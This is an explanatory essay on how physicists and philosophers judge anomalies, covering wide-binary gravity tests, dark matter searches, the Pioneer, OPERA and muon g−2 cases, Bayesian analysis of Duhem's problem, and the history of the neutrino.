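The stars in each pair take hundreds of thousands of years to orbit each other, so astronomers have to judge the strength of gravity from a snapshot of many pairs. Most use data from Gaia, a European satellite that measured how stars move across the sky. Astronomers generally cannot tell how much farther away one star is than the other, or how elongated the orbit is. A faint third star close to one of the pair also adds to that star's speed, which can look like stronger gravity.

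As a result, different groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same catalogue. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that gravity at low accelerations was 1.43 ± 0.06 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. A year later Indranil Banik and colleagues reported that the data favored Newton's law by 19 standard errors. In January 2026 Chae and colleagues used more precise data on 36 pairs of stars, including their speeds along the line of sight, and found that gravity was about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law predicts.

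Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, reanalysed the same 36 pairs and got a factor of 1.00, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Chae and colleagues had used geometry to work out each pair's true separation from its apparent separation on the sky. Saad and Ting instead treated the size of each orbit as an unknown and calculated what astronomers would see. When they switched to a method like that of Chae and colleagues, their answer rose to 1.56, which explains the discrepancy well. But their result of 1.00 is too imprecise to exclude MOND, because a factor of 1.35 is only about one and a half standard errors away.

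Other work from 2026 also mostly favours Newton. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) selected pairs within 130 parsecs (about 420 light-years), discarded those with unreliable data, and found Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. In *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026), Saad and Ting measured speeds along the line of sight to within 8–15 metres per second and kept 57 pairs for the test. The usual value of a₀ disagreed with the data by 2.5 standard errors with the first μ function above and by 1.5 with the second. Every pair had an acceleration high enough, relative to a₀, for the choice of function to matter. *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (2026) found no anomaly either.

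*Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) disputes the results that favour Newton. It reports that the anomaly remains after selecting the data more strictly and accounting for hidden third stars more carefully. *Estimator forensics* fixed a protocol in advance for Gaia's fourth catalogue, to prevent researchers from choosing a method after seeing its result. The catalogue appeared on 2 December 2026 and covers 66 months of observations, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026). For now the evidence leans towards Newton. A firmer result in Newton's favour would count heavily against MOND, but it would not be direct evidence for dark matter.

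### The search for a particle

Experimenters have looked for dark matter particles in underground detectors since the 1980s. Kahlhoefer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet made a convincing detection. The Italian experiment DAMA/LIBRA has recorded a yearly rise and fall in its signals for more than two decades. Dark matter could cause this, since the Earth's speed through the galaxy's dark matter halo changes over the year. But many other sensitive detectors have found no signal consistent with DAMA/LIBRA's under the usual assumptions about how the particles interact.

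The latest hint comes from LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a tank of 10 tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A particle that strikes a xenon atom produces a flash of light and frees some electrons. Dark matter should hit the nucleus, which frees fewer electrons for the same amount of light than hitting one of the atom's electrons, as most ordinary radiation does. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) describes a single event in 220 days of data that looked like a heavy particle hitting a nucleus. Known backgrounds would produce such a result about 0.5% of the time, and the LZ team did not claim a discovery.

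LZ expected about 0.011 background events in that part of the data, but this estimate may itself be uncertain. An ordinary collision with an electron could look the same if unusually many of the freed electrons recombined with xenon ions, here 94% instead of the typical 72%. Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026), in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, show that the published calibration does not determine how rare this is. They constructed alternative distributions that agree with LZ's to about one per cent in the middle but differ by a factor of more than 100,000 at the extreme. They claim only that outsiders cannot check LZ's distribution from the published information, not that it is wrong.

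Defenders of MOND see the long failure to find a dark matter particle as a reason to doubt that one exists. The failure does count against the specific particles that experimenters expected. Cirelli, Strumia and Zupan (2024), in *Dark Matter*, recall that physicists once used "neutralino", the name of a particle predicted by supersymmetry, almost as a synonym for dark matter, until the Large Hadron Collider found no sign of supersymmetry. But all the established evidence for dark matter comes from its gravity, and dark matter may have no other interaction strong enough to detect. Failed searches therefore can't refute dark matter as a whole, and for the same reason its defenders can't treat its survival of those searches as evidence for it.

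### How philosophers and physicists judge the dispute

Milgrom, who says he writes as an advocate, compares a₀ with Planck's constant in quantum theory and the speed of light in relativity. Each marks where an older theory stops working, and each appears in many apparently unrelated phenomena. The comparison is reasonable for galaxies because a₀ has the same value across many galaxies of different sizes and types, unlike Hall's fitted exponent, which worked for Mercury but not for the Moon. However, a₀ alone is not enough to explain the observations of galaxy clusters.

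The astrophysicist David Merritt goes further and argues that MOND is superior to the standard model of cosmology by the criteria of Popper and Lakatos, largely because it made many successful predictions. Duerr and Wolf apply the criteria of Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Larry Laudan and reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than the standard model does, but think its failures elsewhere outweigh this. They also judge MOND more ad hoc than dark matter, using the philosopher Samuel Schindler's account, in which a hypothesis is ad hoc if it fits poorly with other scientific knowledge.

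Such a standard tends to favour established theories, since new laws nearly always fit poorly with accepted ones. But Duerr and Wolf's case also rests on how well MOND fits the observed facts, and here the evidence favours the standard model. The standard model can accommodate the regularities in galaxies, even though it did not predict them, whereas MOND can accommodate the microwave background only by adding a field that produces many of the effects attributed to dark matter. Dark matter is therefore the better overall explanation at present, although physicists still need to explain in detail why a₀ works so well in galaxies. Some have proposed hybrids, in which dark matter exists but produces MOND-like forces inside galaxies. Duerr and Wolf call these "ugly solutions" but accept that one of them could be right.

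Supporters of dark matter compare it to Neptune, while supporters of modified gravity compare it to Vulcan. Lahav and Massimi doubt that these comparisons can settle the question, because astronomers learned only afterwards that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't. They think the broad support for general relativity justifies keeping the standard model for now, but that it will be hard to choose between dark matter and modified gravity until someone detects dark matter directly.

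In the early 1930s, some energy and angular momentum seemed to disappear when atomic nuclei emitted electrons. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation laws, while Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, about a quarter of a century later. Astronomers, by contrast, spent more than forty years looking for a planet that turned out not to exist. The search for dark matter particles has now lasted about forty years.

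## How were some anomalies traced to instruments, calculations or ordinary causes?

Since the late 1990s, physicists have considered new physics as an explanation for three anomalies that now have explanations requiring no new matter or laws. Waste heat slowed two spacecraft, and a badly connected cable made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed slightly more magnetic than predicted, most probably because the prediction was calculated inaccurately.

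### How physicists check a residual

Repeating a measurement averages out random error, but not a fault that is present every time. A second instrument helps more, as long as it does not share the faulty part.

Physicists also check whether a result changes with nuisance variables, which should not affect it, such as the time of day. This kind of check can only reveal a fault whose effect varies between measurements. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result of a Fermilab experiment that stored muons in a magnetic ring. The result did not depend significantly on the time of day, the magnet's current or the strength of its field, and the individual detectors differed by no more than chance would explain.

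Successive residuals provide another clue. If the errors are independent, one residual contains no information about the next. For n residuals e₁, e₂, … eₙ that average zero, the correlation between neighbours is roughly

r = (e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + … + eₙ₋₁eₙ) / (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²).

With independent errors, r lies within about ±2/√n in 95% of cases. A larger value means that something is drifting or missing from the model, and that the data contain less information than they seem to. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with distance, 100 readings contain only about as much information as 33 independent ones. Slow drift could have produced Miller's ether wind.

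Physicists split the residuals into waves of different frequencies to find repeating patterns. When the Fermilab team fitted its data without allowing for oscillations of the muon beam, the residuals had sharp peaks at the frequencies of those oscillations. The peaks vanished once the fit included the oscillations. Earlier runs had also left a slowly changing residual, which the team later traced largely to a slight loss of detector sensitivity when many particles arrived together.

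Finally, anyone who searches in many places will sometimes find a large residual by chance. An upward fluctuation of three standard errors (3σ) has a probability of about 0.00135 in any one place. In 100 independent places, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The more places a search covers, the more likely it is to find an excess by chance. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the example of the Higgs boson, for which the ATLAS experiment found an excess of 5.9σ at one mass. The figure fell to 5.1σ after allowing for all the masses searched, because a chance excess was about 100 times more likely somewhere in the range than at that one mass. In the 1960s physicists could not calculate this correction for individual results, so they required a large margin instead. The usual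 threshold is now 5σ, which protects against chance excesses but not against equipment faults such as a bad cable.

### The Pioneer spacecraft

NASA launched Pioneer 10 and 11 in the early 1970s, and engineers tracked their speed from the Doppler shift of their radio signals. Far from the Sun, both craft slowed slightly more than expected, as if they had an extra acceleration towards the Sun of (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². This is less than a ten-billionth of the acceleration of a falling object on Earth.

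The residual did not look like noise. *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, by Anderson, Lau and colleagues, described it as constant and argued that the data did not support the heat-based explanations others had proposed. The two craft showed similar residuals while leaving the solar system in roughly opposite directions. *Thermal Analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2008) took this agreement as a sign of a common and "possibly new" cause, though it also investigated heat. *Modelling the reflective thermal contribution to the acceleration of the Pioneer spacecraft* (2011) cites two proposals to modify gravity and one work that considers the mass of the Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune. But the two craft had nearly the same design, so a design fault would affect both.

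Heat radiation carries momentum, so a craft that radiates more heat in one direction accelerates in the other. The acceleration is

a = ηQ/(mc),

where Q is the heat output, m the mass, c the speed of light, and η the fraction of the heat that produces a net push. For a craft of about 250 kg, the anomaly required an imbalance of only about 65 watts. The plutonium generators on Pioneer 10 produced 2,578 watts of heat in 1972.

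This explanation implied that the push should weaken as the plutonium decayed. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* proposed looking for the decline in data from a longer period. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.74 years, so its heat output falls by about 9% in 11.5 years, the period covered by the first analyses, and by 21% in 30 years.

Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, recovered design documents and the temperature and power readings the spacecraft had sent back. They used these to build a computer model of Pioneer 10 with about 3,300 surface elements, and calculated where the heat went. Separately, they estimated from the Doppler data how much push the generators and the electronics had to provide. The thermal model accounted for about 80% of the required acceleration. The missing 20% was not significant because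 the model's uncertainty was about 26%, mostly because nobody knew how the generators' paint had aged.

The calculated push and the acceleration in the Doppler data also declined at consistent rates, halving every 37 ± 7 years and every 29 ± 2 years respectively. Both declined faster than the plutonium decayed because slightly more than half of the push came from the electronics, whose power supply fell by about half between 3 and 70 AU from the Sun.

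Turyshev and colleagues did not model Pioneer 11 in the same detail, but spot checks revealed no surprises. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) disputes their conclusion and attributes only 12.1 ± 5.7% of the anomaly to heat. That figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 6 ± 6% and 80% with an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points. These are too far apart for their average to mean much, and the lower one gets more than 90% of the weight. The 2012 model is more convincing because it reproduced temperatures that the craft had recorded.

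### OPERA's early neutrinos

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had reached their detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to travel the 730 km, so the neutrinos seemed to be about 25 parts in a million faster. The early arrival was about six times its estimated error.

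Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 were already some evidence against OPERA's result, because they had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. But they had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos, so both measurements could have been right if a neutrino's speed increased with its energy.

CERN produced the neutrinos from bursts of protons that lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team could not tell exactly when a particular neutrino had left. They had to compare the overall timing of the protons with that of about 15,000 detected neutrinos, and a mistake in this comparison could have shifted the result. In October and November 2011, CERN therefore sent pulses of about 3 nanoseconds, which allowed the team to time each neutrino separately. The neutrinos still appeared to arrive early. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical comparison but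 not an error in the clock, because both tests used the same one.

The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) traces a timing error to a badly connected cable. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried time signals from the surface to the underground clock. The signal took 40,995.5 nanoseconds in 2006 but 41,068.6 in December 2011. The bad connection let too little light through, so the receiver's electrical pulse rose more slowly and triggered the clock about 73 nanoseconds late. The clock therefore recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. When technicians fixed the connection, the delay fell to 40,994.1 nanoseconds.

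The clock's oscillator also ran fast, by about one part in eight million. This made neutrinos look late by up to 74 nanoseconds, depending on when they arrived within the clock's 0.6-second cycle, and so hid part of the error caused by the cable.

Muons from cosmic rays confirmed the diagnosis. Some crossed the mountain almost horizontally and passed through both OPERA and LVD, a detector 160 metres away. Their apparent travel time between the two detectors changed abruptly by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and changed back in December 2011. All the neutrino data came from the years between. After both corrections, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed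 neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector, and OPERA's corrected result agrees with theirs.

The OPERA data showed no significant difference between day and night, between seasons, or between strong and weak pulses, but a constant cable delay would not cause any such difference.

### The muon's magnetism

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes its strength. In the simplest quantum theory, g is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise g slightly, and physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. Undiscovered particles would also affect g, so a difference between the measured and calculated values of a might reveal them.

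An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found such a difference in 2001. *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) cites a 2001 paper that called the muon's magnetism a "harbinger" of new physics. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's magnetic ring with new detectors and confirmed the measurement in 2021. By then the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, gave a value about four standard errors below the measured one, according to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026).

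The least certain part of the calculation was a term for photons that briefly turn into quarks and antiquarks. Theorists used to obtain it from experiments in which electrons and positrons annihilate into hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. They calculated

(αm/3π)² ∫ K(s)R(s)/s² ds,

where α sets the strength of electromagnetism, m is the muon's mass, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the measured rate of hadron production relative to a standard rate, and K(s) is a known function. The factor 1/s² gives most weight to low energies, where the collisions mainly produce pairs of particles called pions. A small error in the pion measurements therefore has a large effect.

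The alternative is lattice QCD, in which computers calculate the term directly from the theory of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. By 2025 this method was accurate enough to use. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) compares the 2020 estimate from collisions, 6,931 ± 40, with the 2025 estimate from lattice QCD, 7,132 ± 61 (both in units of 10⁻¹¹).

*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives a calculated total of 116,592,033 ± 62 with the new term. The measured average, which includes Fermilab's final data, is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. The difference is 38 ± 63. With the 2020 term, the difference would be 239, more than five times its estimated error.

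The calculation had changed much more than the measurement. Fermilab corrected its earlier results by no more than 98 parts per billion, whereas a difference of 239 is about 2,000 parts per billion. The evidence for Planet X had disappeared in a similar way, when a better mass for Neptune changed the predicted orbit of Uranus.

Theorists said they chose the lattice calculation because the collision data had become inconsistent. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, explain that a new pion measurement from CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, differed from one by the Italian experiment KLOE by more than 5σ. Nobody had found good grounds for rejecting either measurement, and averaging them would have been meaningless. The lattice result rests on 17 papers from eight independent groups.

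Newer collision data also support it. Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026), in *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section*, analysed the full data from BABAR, an experiment in California, and kept the result hidden from themselves until they had checked the method. Their value for the pion contribution agrees with CMD-3 and the lattice calculations, but differs from KLOE's by 4.2σ and from BESIII's, measured in China, by 3.0σ.

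Physicists still have to explain why the older data disagree. The computer simulations used to correct the data may have been too simple. CMD-3 found more pions going in some directions than a simulation predicted, and the mismatch disappeared when theorists stopped treating pions as points. This error did not affect CMD-3's total rate, but similar errors might have affected other experiments. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) instead attributes most of the disagreement to a missing correction for how photons mix with a short-lived particle, the rho meson. New particles could still have a small effect on the muon, because the calculation is about four times less precise than the measurement.

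### Why a pattern was not enough

| Case | Time from announcement to explanation | Evidence that settled it | Pattern beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 1998 to 2012 | Thermal model based on flight records | Steady, sunward, and alike in two craft |
| OPERA | September 2011 to February 2012 | Measured delay in the fibre, confirmed by cosmic rays | Same offset with long and short pulses |
| Muon | 2001 to 2025 | Lattice calculations by several groups | Same gap in two experiments |

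How long each explanation took depended largely on what physicists could inspect. OPERA's team could examine the cable directly, but the Pioneer spacecraft were billions of kilometres away, and theorists needed years to make lattice calculations precise enough.

All three residuals looked systematic and recurred when physicists repeated the measurement or reanalysed the data, which was good evidence against chance but not for new kinds of things. A loose cable delays every signal by the same amount, and an approximation leaves out the same term every time, so both produce regular errors. Physicists learned more from evidence about the apparatus or the calculation. The Pioneers' acceleration faded as their power supply declined, OPERA's offset also appeared in cosmic rays, which did not come from CERN, and the muon discrepancy depended on how theorists calculated a single term.

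## Which criteria separated fixable anomalies from broken frameworks?

A regular pattern was not enough to separate Mercury's anomaly from the Pioneers', so scientists needed other criteria as well. The historical cases suggest five tests:

1. Structure. Does the residual recur, and can anyone predict it from known variables?
2. Independent trace. Does the proposed repair show up in evidence other than the residual it was invented to explain?
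3. Cost. How many adjustable parts does each repair add, and does it predict anything new in return?
4. Unification. Does one rule or constant account for the residual in many separate cases?
5. Rival. Does another framework explain both the old successes and the residual?

Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan all proposed standards for judging theories, and these tests are mostly versions of theirs. Each test can mislead.

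### Structure

Popper urged scientists to try to refute their theories, but Duerr and Wolf explain that he rejected the common reading that one conflicting observation is enough. In his view, a result counts against a theory only once the scientific community accepts the result, which may turn out to be a fluke or the product of an unreliable technique. The structure test checks for flukes. Rayleigh's residual grew in step with the share of nitrogen that came from air, which would not happen by chance.

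Errors from faulty equipment can pass the test too, but the variable a residual follows is often a clue to its cause. For example, the Pioneers' extra acceleration decreased along with their power supply, whereas OPERA's constant offset was much less of a clue.

### Independent traces

Popper distrusted changes that serve only to protect a theory from refutation. The naturalist Philip Gosse made one in 1857, when he defended the biblical creation by proposing that God had made the rocks with fossils already in them. This explanation fits any fossil and has no other consequences that anyone could check. Proposing a new planet is a better repair, because astronomers can look for the light it reflects and its pull on its neighbours. Smith argues that gravity researchers required such checkable effects of any source they proposed.

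A failed search should count against a repair only as far as the search could have succeeded, so the test need not wrongly rule out things that are real but hard to detect, such as the neutrino and, if it exists, dark matter. The eclipse photographs counted against Vulcan because they could have shown it. No failed search could count against Lorentz's ether, because his theory made it undetectable.

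### Cost

Lakatos distinguished a framework's "hard core", which scientists protect, from the auxiliary assumptions they adjust around it. He called a series of repairs progressive if they predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if they only account for what observers have already found. Positing Neptune was a progressive repair, but the attempts to explain Mercury's orbit with unseen matter had become degenerating by 1905. Another criterion is the number of adjustable parameters, since a model with enough of them can fit random error.

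Lakatos set no date by which a degenerating framework must recover, so the test cannot show when to abandon it. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) adds that Lakatos conceded scientists can defend any hard core progressively. Counting the adjustable numbers in each repair can also favour the wrong one, since Hall's mistaken change to the law of gravity needed one and Neptune needed several. The test is more useful for following a trend across repairs. If each repair needs as many adjustable numbers as the last but predicts less, scientists would probably do better to work on something else, even if nobody can say that the framework is false.

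### Unification

Laudan judged theories by the problems they solve, and he counted an unexplained fact against a theory even if the fact did not contradict it. Caamaño-Alegre's *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies* discusses Laudan's examples of such facts. One is that every planet's motion in Ptolemy's system has a part that follows the Sun. Ptolemy's circles could fit this pattern, so a list of residuals would not have included it. Copernicus explained the pattern for all five planets by the Earth's motion. A rule that replaces many separate coincidences deserves more belief than its fit alone would justify.

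However, an anomaly that appears in separate cases may have a mundane common cause. The two Pioneers shared a design, and astronomers timed the Moon, Mercury and the Sun with the same uneven clock, the rotating Earth. In both examples, it would have been a mistake to assume that the common cause had to be a new law. The range of cases also matters. Milgrom's a₀ works across many kinds of galaxy but leaves galaxy clusters unexplained.

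### Rivals

Kuhn argued that persistent anomalies can cause a crisis and start a search for alternatives, but that scientists abandon a framework, or "paradigm", only when they have another to adopt. Laudan went further, arguing that an unsolved problem becomes an anomaly for a theory only once some other theory has solved it. Alan Musgrave objected that Mercury's orbit would then have been no anomaly for Newton's theory before 1915. Caamaño-Alegre sides with Musgrave, and the history supports them, because astronomers had good reason for concern once Newcomb and Brown had ruled out the main repairs.

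Kuhn's claim fits these cases. Astronomers gave up circles for ellipses and Newton's law for Einstein's, and physicists gave up the ether after relativity offered another account of the same equations. But the claim describes what scientists abandon, and it does not imply that they should stay confident in a framework until a replacement appears.

A new theory should not have to explain everything its predecessors explained, because Newton's would have failed that test. The planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, a fact that Kepler and Descartes had accommodated but Newton's mechanics left unexplained. Astronomers were right to accept this loss in return for much better predictions. Laplace later suggested that the planets' common origin explained the pattern, and his explanation required no change to Newton's laws.

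### The cases compared

In this table, "later" marks evidence that scientists did not have when they first had to judge the repair.

| Repair | Structure | Independent trace | Cost | Unification | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | Yes, followed the nitrogen's source | Yes, new spectral lines | One gas; predicted extra argon in water | Yes, eight preparations | Three-atom nitrogen, wrong density |
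| Neptune | Yes | Yes, seen the first night | One planet; predicted its position | Later: also disturbed Saturn | None that worked |
| Vulcan | Yes | Reported, never replicated | One planet; did not reappear when predicted | No, conflicted with other orbits | Later: general relativity |
| Hall's exponent | Yes | Later: absent from the Moon's motion | One number | Four planets; later failed for the Moon | Later: general relativity |
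| Planet X | Apparent; later vanished | Pluto; later found too light | One planet; position right by chance | No | Not needed |
| More epicycles for Mars | Yes, up to 8 arcminutes | None possible | Two more circles; nothing new | No, new sizes for each planet | Kepler's ellipse |
| Lorentz's ether | Yes, no experiment found a wind | None possible | No adjustable constant, but an assumption about every force | One set of equations, with a coincidence | Later: special relativity |
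| Dark matter | Yes | Through gravity only | About two numbers per galaxy | Strong across scales, weaker within galaxies | MOND, weak on clusters |
| MOND | Yes | Wide binaries, mostly negative so far | One constant; predicted galaxy relations | Galaxies but not clusters | Dark matter |
| Pioneer's waste heat | Yes; later seen to fade | Later: flight temperatures | No new kind of thing | Two craft of one design | New gravity, not needed |
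| OPERA's cable | Yes, constant offset | Yes, measured delay | No new kind of thing | Neutrinos and cosmic rays | Faster-than-light neutrinos, not needed |
| Muon recalculation | Yes, in two experiments | Newer pion data | No new kind of thing | Several groups agree | New particles, not needed |

The tests available earliest are also the least decisive. Scientists could usually apply the structure and cost tests at once, because these need only the data and the proposal. The independent-trace test took one night for Neptune and decades for Vulcan. The unification test depended on how accurately scientists had measured the other cases, and in 1895 the figures for Venus, the Earth and Mars were too uncertain to count against Hall's proposal. The rival test often came last, and nobody could apply it to Mercury until Einstein finished his theory.

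Before anyone had searched, Neptune and Vulcan would have scored almost the same, since each explained a well-established residual by adding one planet. Vulcan seemed to pass the independent-trace test when observers reported seeing it, but nobody replicated the sightings. Pluto existed but had too little mass to cause the residuals that had prompted the search for it. A trace should therefore count only if other observers can find it and it is large enough to cause the residual.

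### How much one failed prediction should count

Duhem relied on good sense to decide which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, but some philosophers use probabilities instead. They apply Bayes's theorem, multiplying the initial probability of each possibility by how strongly it predicted the result, then rescaling the products to add up to 1.

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) reworks his 1979 example about the Moon's motion, which appears to speed up slightly over the centuries. Laplace derived the observed rate from Newton's theory, which scientists regarded as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected result no longer matched the observations. Scientists then treated the same data as only a minor embarrassment for Newton's theory, and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that effects such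 as tidal friction were too small to matter.

Dorling gives Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the observed result is impossible. If the auxiliary is false, the result is about equally likely whether Newton's theory is true or not, so its relative likelihood can be set at 1 in both cases. If Newton's theory is false but the auxiliary is true, only a rival theory could explain the result. Dorling estimates that such rivals deserve about 2% of the total probability of all alternatives to Newton's theory.

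| Theory | Auxiliary | Before | Relative likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.4012, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The theory's probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

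The 2% affects this outcome more than the theory's high starting probability does. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so the result still counts mainly against the auxiliary. But if every rival had predicted the result, the original starting values would lead to 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary. Dorling contrasts Newton with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall. Plenty of other theories implied that they would rise, so the failure damaged Marx's theory much more.

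Mayo objects that this reconstructs scientists' opinions without showing where the error is, since someone who swapped the theory and the auxiliary throughout the calculation would blame the theory instead. That is true if the likelihoods are swapped too, but not if only the starting probabilities are. The dispute is therefore largely about the 2%, a guess that has to cover theories nobody has thought of. Mayo also thinks a failed prediction cannot by itself justify near-certainty that the auxiliary is false. Scientists may only have failed to test the auxiliary well enough to blame the theory, in which case they should test it. This is better practical advice than a calculation, but the calculation shows which beliefs would make it reasonable to protect the theory.

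With Dorling's numbers, repeated failures can reverse the verdict. Suppose each new failure involves a different auxiliary, also given a probability of 0.6, and the same 2% of rivals predict every failure. Newton's theory can accommodate each failure only if that auxiliary is false, so its weight is multiplied by 0.4 each time, while the weight of those rivals stays the same.

| Failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
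|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the theory | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.606 | 0.406 |

The theory seems almost unharmed by the first several failures, then quickly loses its lead. However, if one false auxiliary could explain all the failures, the theory would stay at 0.897 no matter how many there were. Scientists therefore need to know whether a framework's anomalies are separate.

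If the 2% were zero, the theory would stay at 0.9 forever. This resembles Kuhn's claim that anomalies alone do not overturn a framework. But a cautious scientist should reserve some probability for theories not yet invented, some of which might predict the failures, so confidence in a framework can fall before anyone has a replacement.

### A trial case: beta decay

Beta decay offers a modest check on the five tests because none of them came from it, though the answer is already known. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and becomes a nucleus of another element. If nothing else leaves, conservation of energy and momentum requires all the electrons from one kind of nucleus to have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that their energies instead covered a continuous range. Lise Meitner suspected that the electrons started with the same energy and lost different amounts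 on the way out.

Franklin's *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* describes how Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested in 1927 whether electrons were merely losing energy inside the source. They measured the heat from radium E, a form of bismuth that emits electrons with at most 1,050,000 electronvolts (eV) and about 390,000 on average. If the electrons had been losing energy inside the source, the heat should have been more than a million eV per decay. Ellis and Wooster found 344,000 ± 40,000, so about two thirds of the expected energy was missing. Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment with better equipment and got 337,000 ± 20,000. Meitner wrote to Ellis that he was right and that she did not understand the result at all.

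Bohr proposed that energy is conserved only on average in such processes. In December 1930 Pauli proposed instead that an unseen neutral particle carries off the rest, so the two energies always add up to the same total. Brown, in *The idea of the neutrino*, stresses that Pauli had a second reason. Physicists thought that a nitrogen-14 nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons. These 21 particles each have a spin of ½, and an odd number of such spins cannot add up to a whole number, yet the measured spin of the nucleus was 1. Adding seven of Pauli's particles, also with spin ½, would make the number even and allow a spin of 1.

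The tests would not have settled the matter in 1930. The residual clearly had structure. Pauli's repair required one new kind of particle when physicists recognized only two kinds of matter particle, and he admitted that someone would probably have seen it already. Bohr's proposal added no particle, but it gave up energy conservation, which had worked everywhere else, and put no definite law in its place. Unification favoured Pauli because his particle was meant to explain both the missing energy and nitrogen's spin, but this reason was partly mistaken. After Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, physicists came to explain the spin by describing the nitrogen nucleus as seven protons and seven neutrons, with no electrons or neutrinos in it. The spin anomaly had therefore come from a wrong ontology of the nucleus, although a missing particle did account for the missing energy.

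Pauli thought the upper end of the electrons' energy range would decide between him and Bohr. If energy balanced only on average, there should be no sharp limit. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that there was one, equal to the energy difference between the two nuclei. They pointed out that if the energy not carried by the electron disappeared, energy would not be conserved even on average, because electrons could have less energy than the limit but never more. *An Investigation of the Upper Limit of the Thorium C + C″* (1935) reports a cloud-chamber experiment that agreed fairly well with another group's value for the limit and found no electrons above it.

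By then Enrico Fermi had turned Pauli's idea into a quantitative theory, in which the neutrino was created at the moment of decay. The theory predicted how the shape of the energy distribution depends on the neutrino's mass. Henderson, in *The Mass of the Neutrino*, compared the predicted shapes with measurements and concluded that the mass was zero or a very small fraction of the electron's. Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte had also worked out a theory, which gave up energy conservation, and Brown notes that it received as much time as Fermi's at a 1934 conference in London. Bohr withdrew his proposal in 1936. *Neutrinos and the Standard Model* quotes him as writing that the grounds for serious doubt were "now largely removed".

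The tests therefore favoured the neutrino about twenty years before anyone detected it in 1956. If physicists had strictly required an independent trace, they would have had to wait until then to reach that judgement. The sharp limit and the shape of the distribution both came from the same electrons that had posed the puzzle, but they were real tests of Pauli's idea because he had not used either to propose the particle.

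### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Pauli did not feel sure enough to publish his proposal in 1930, but he asked experimenters how they might detect the particle. In 1977, Laudan called this attitude pursuit, which means working on a theory, as distinct from acceptance, which means treating it as if it were true. *Scientific Promise* (2026) quotes Laudan's remark that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable" than their rivals.

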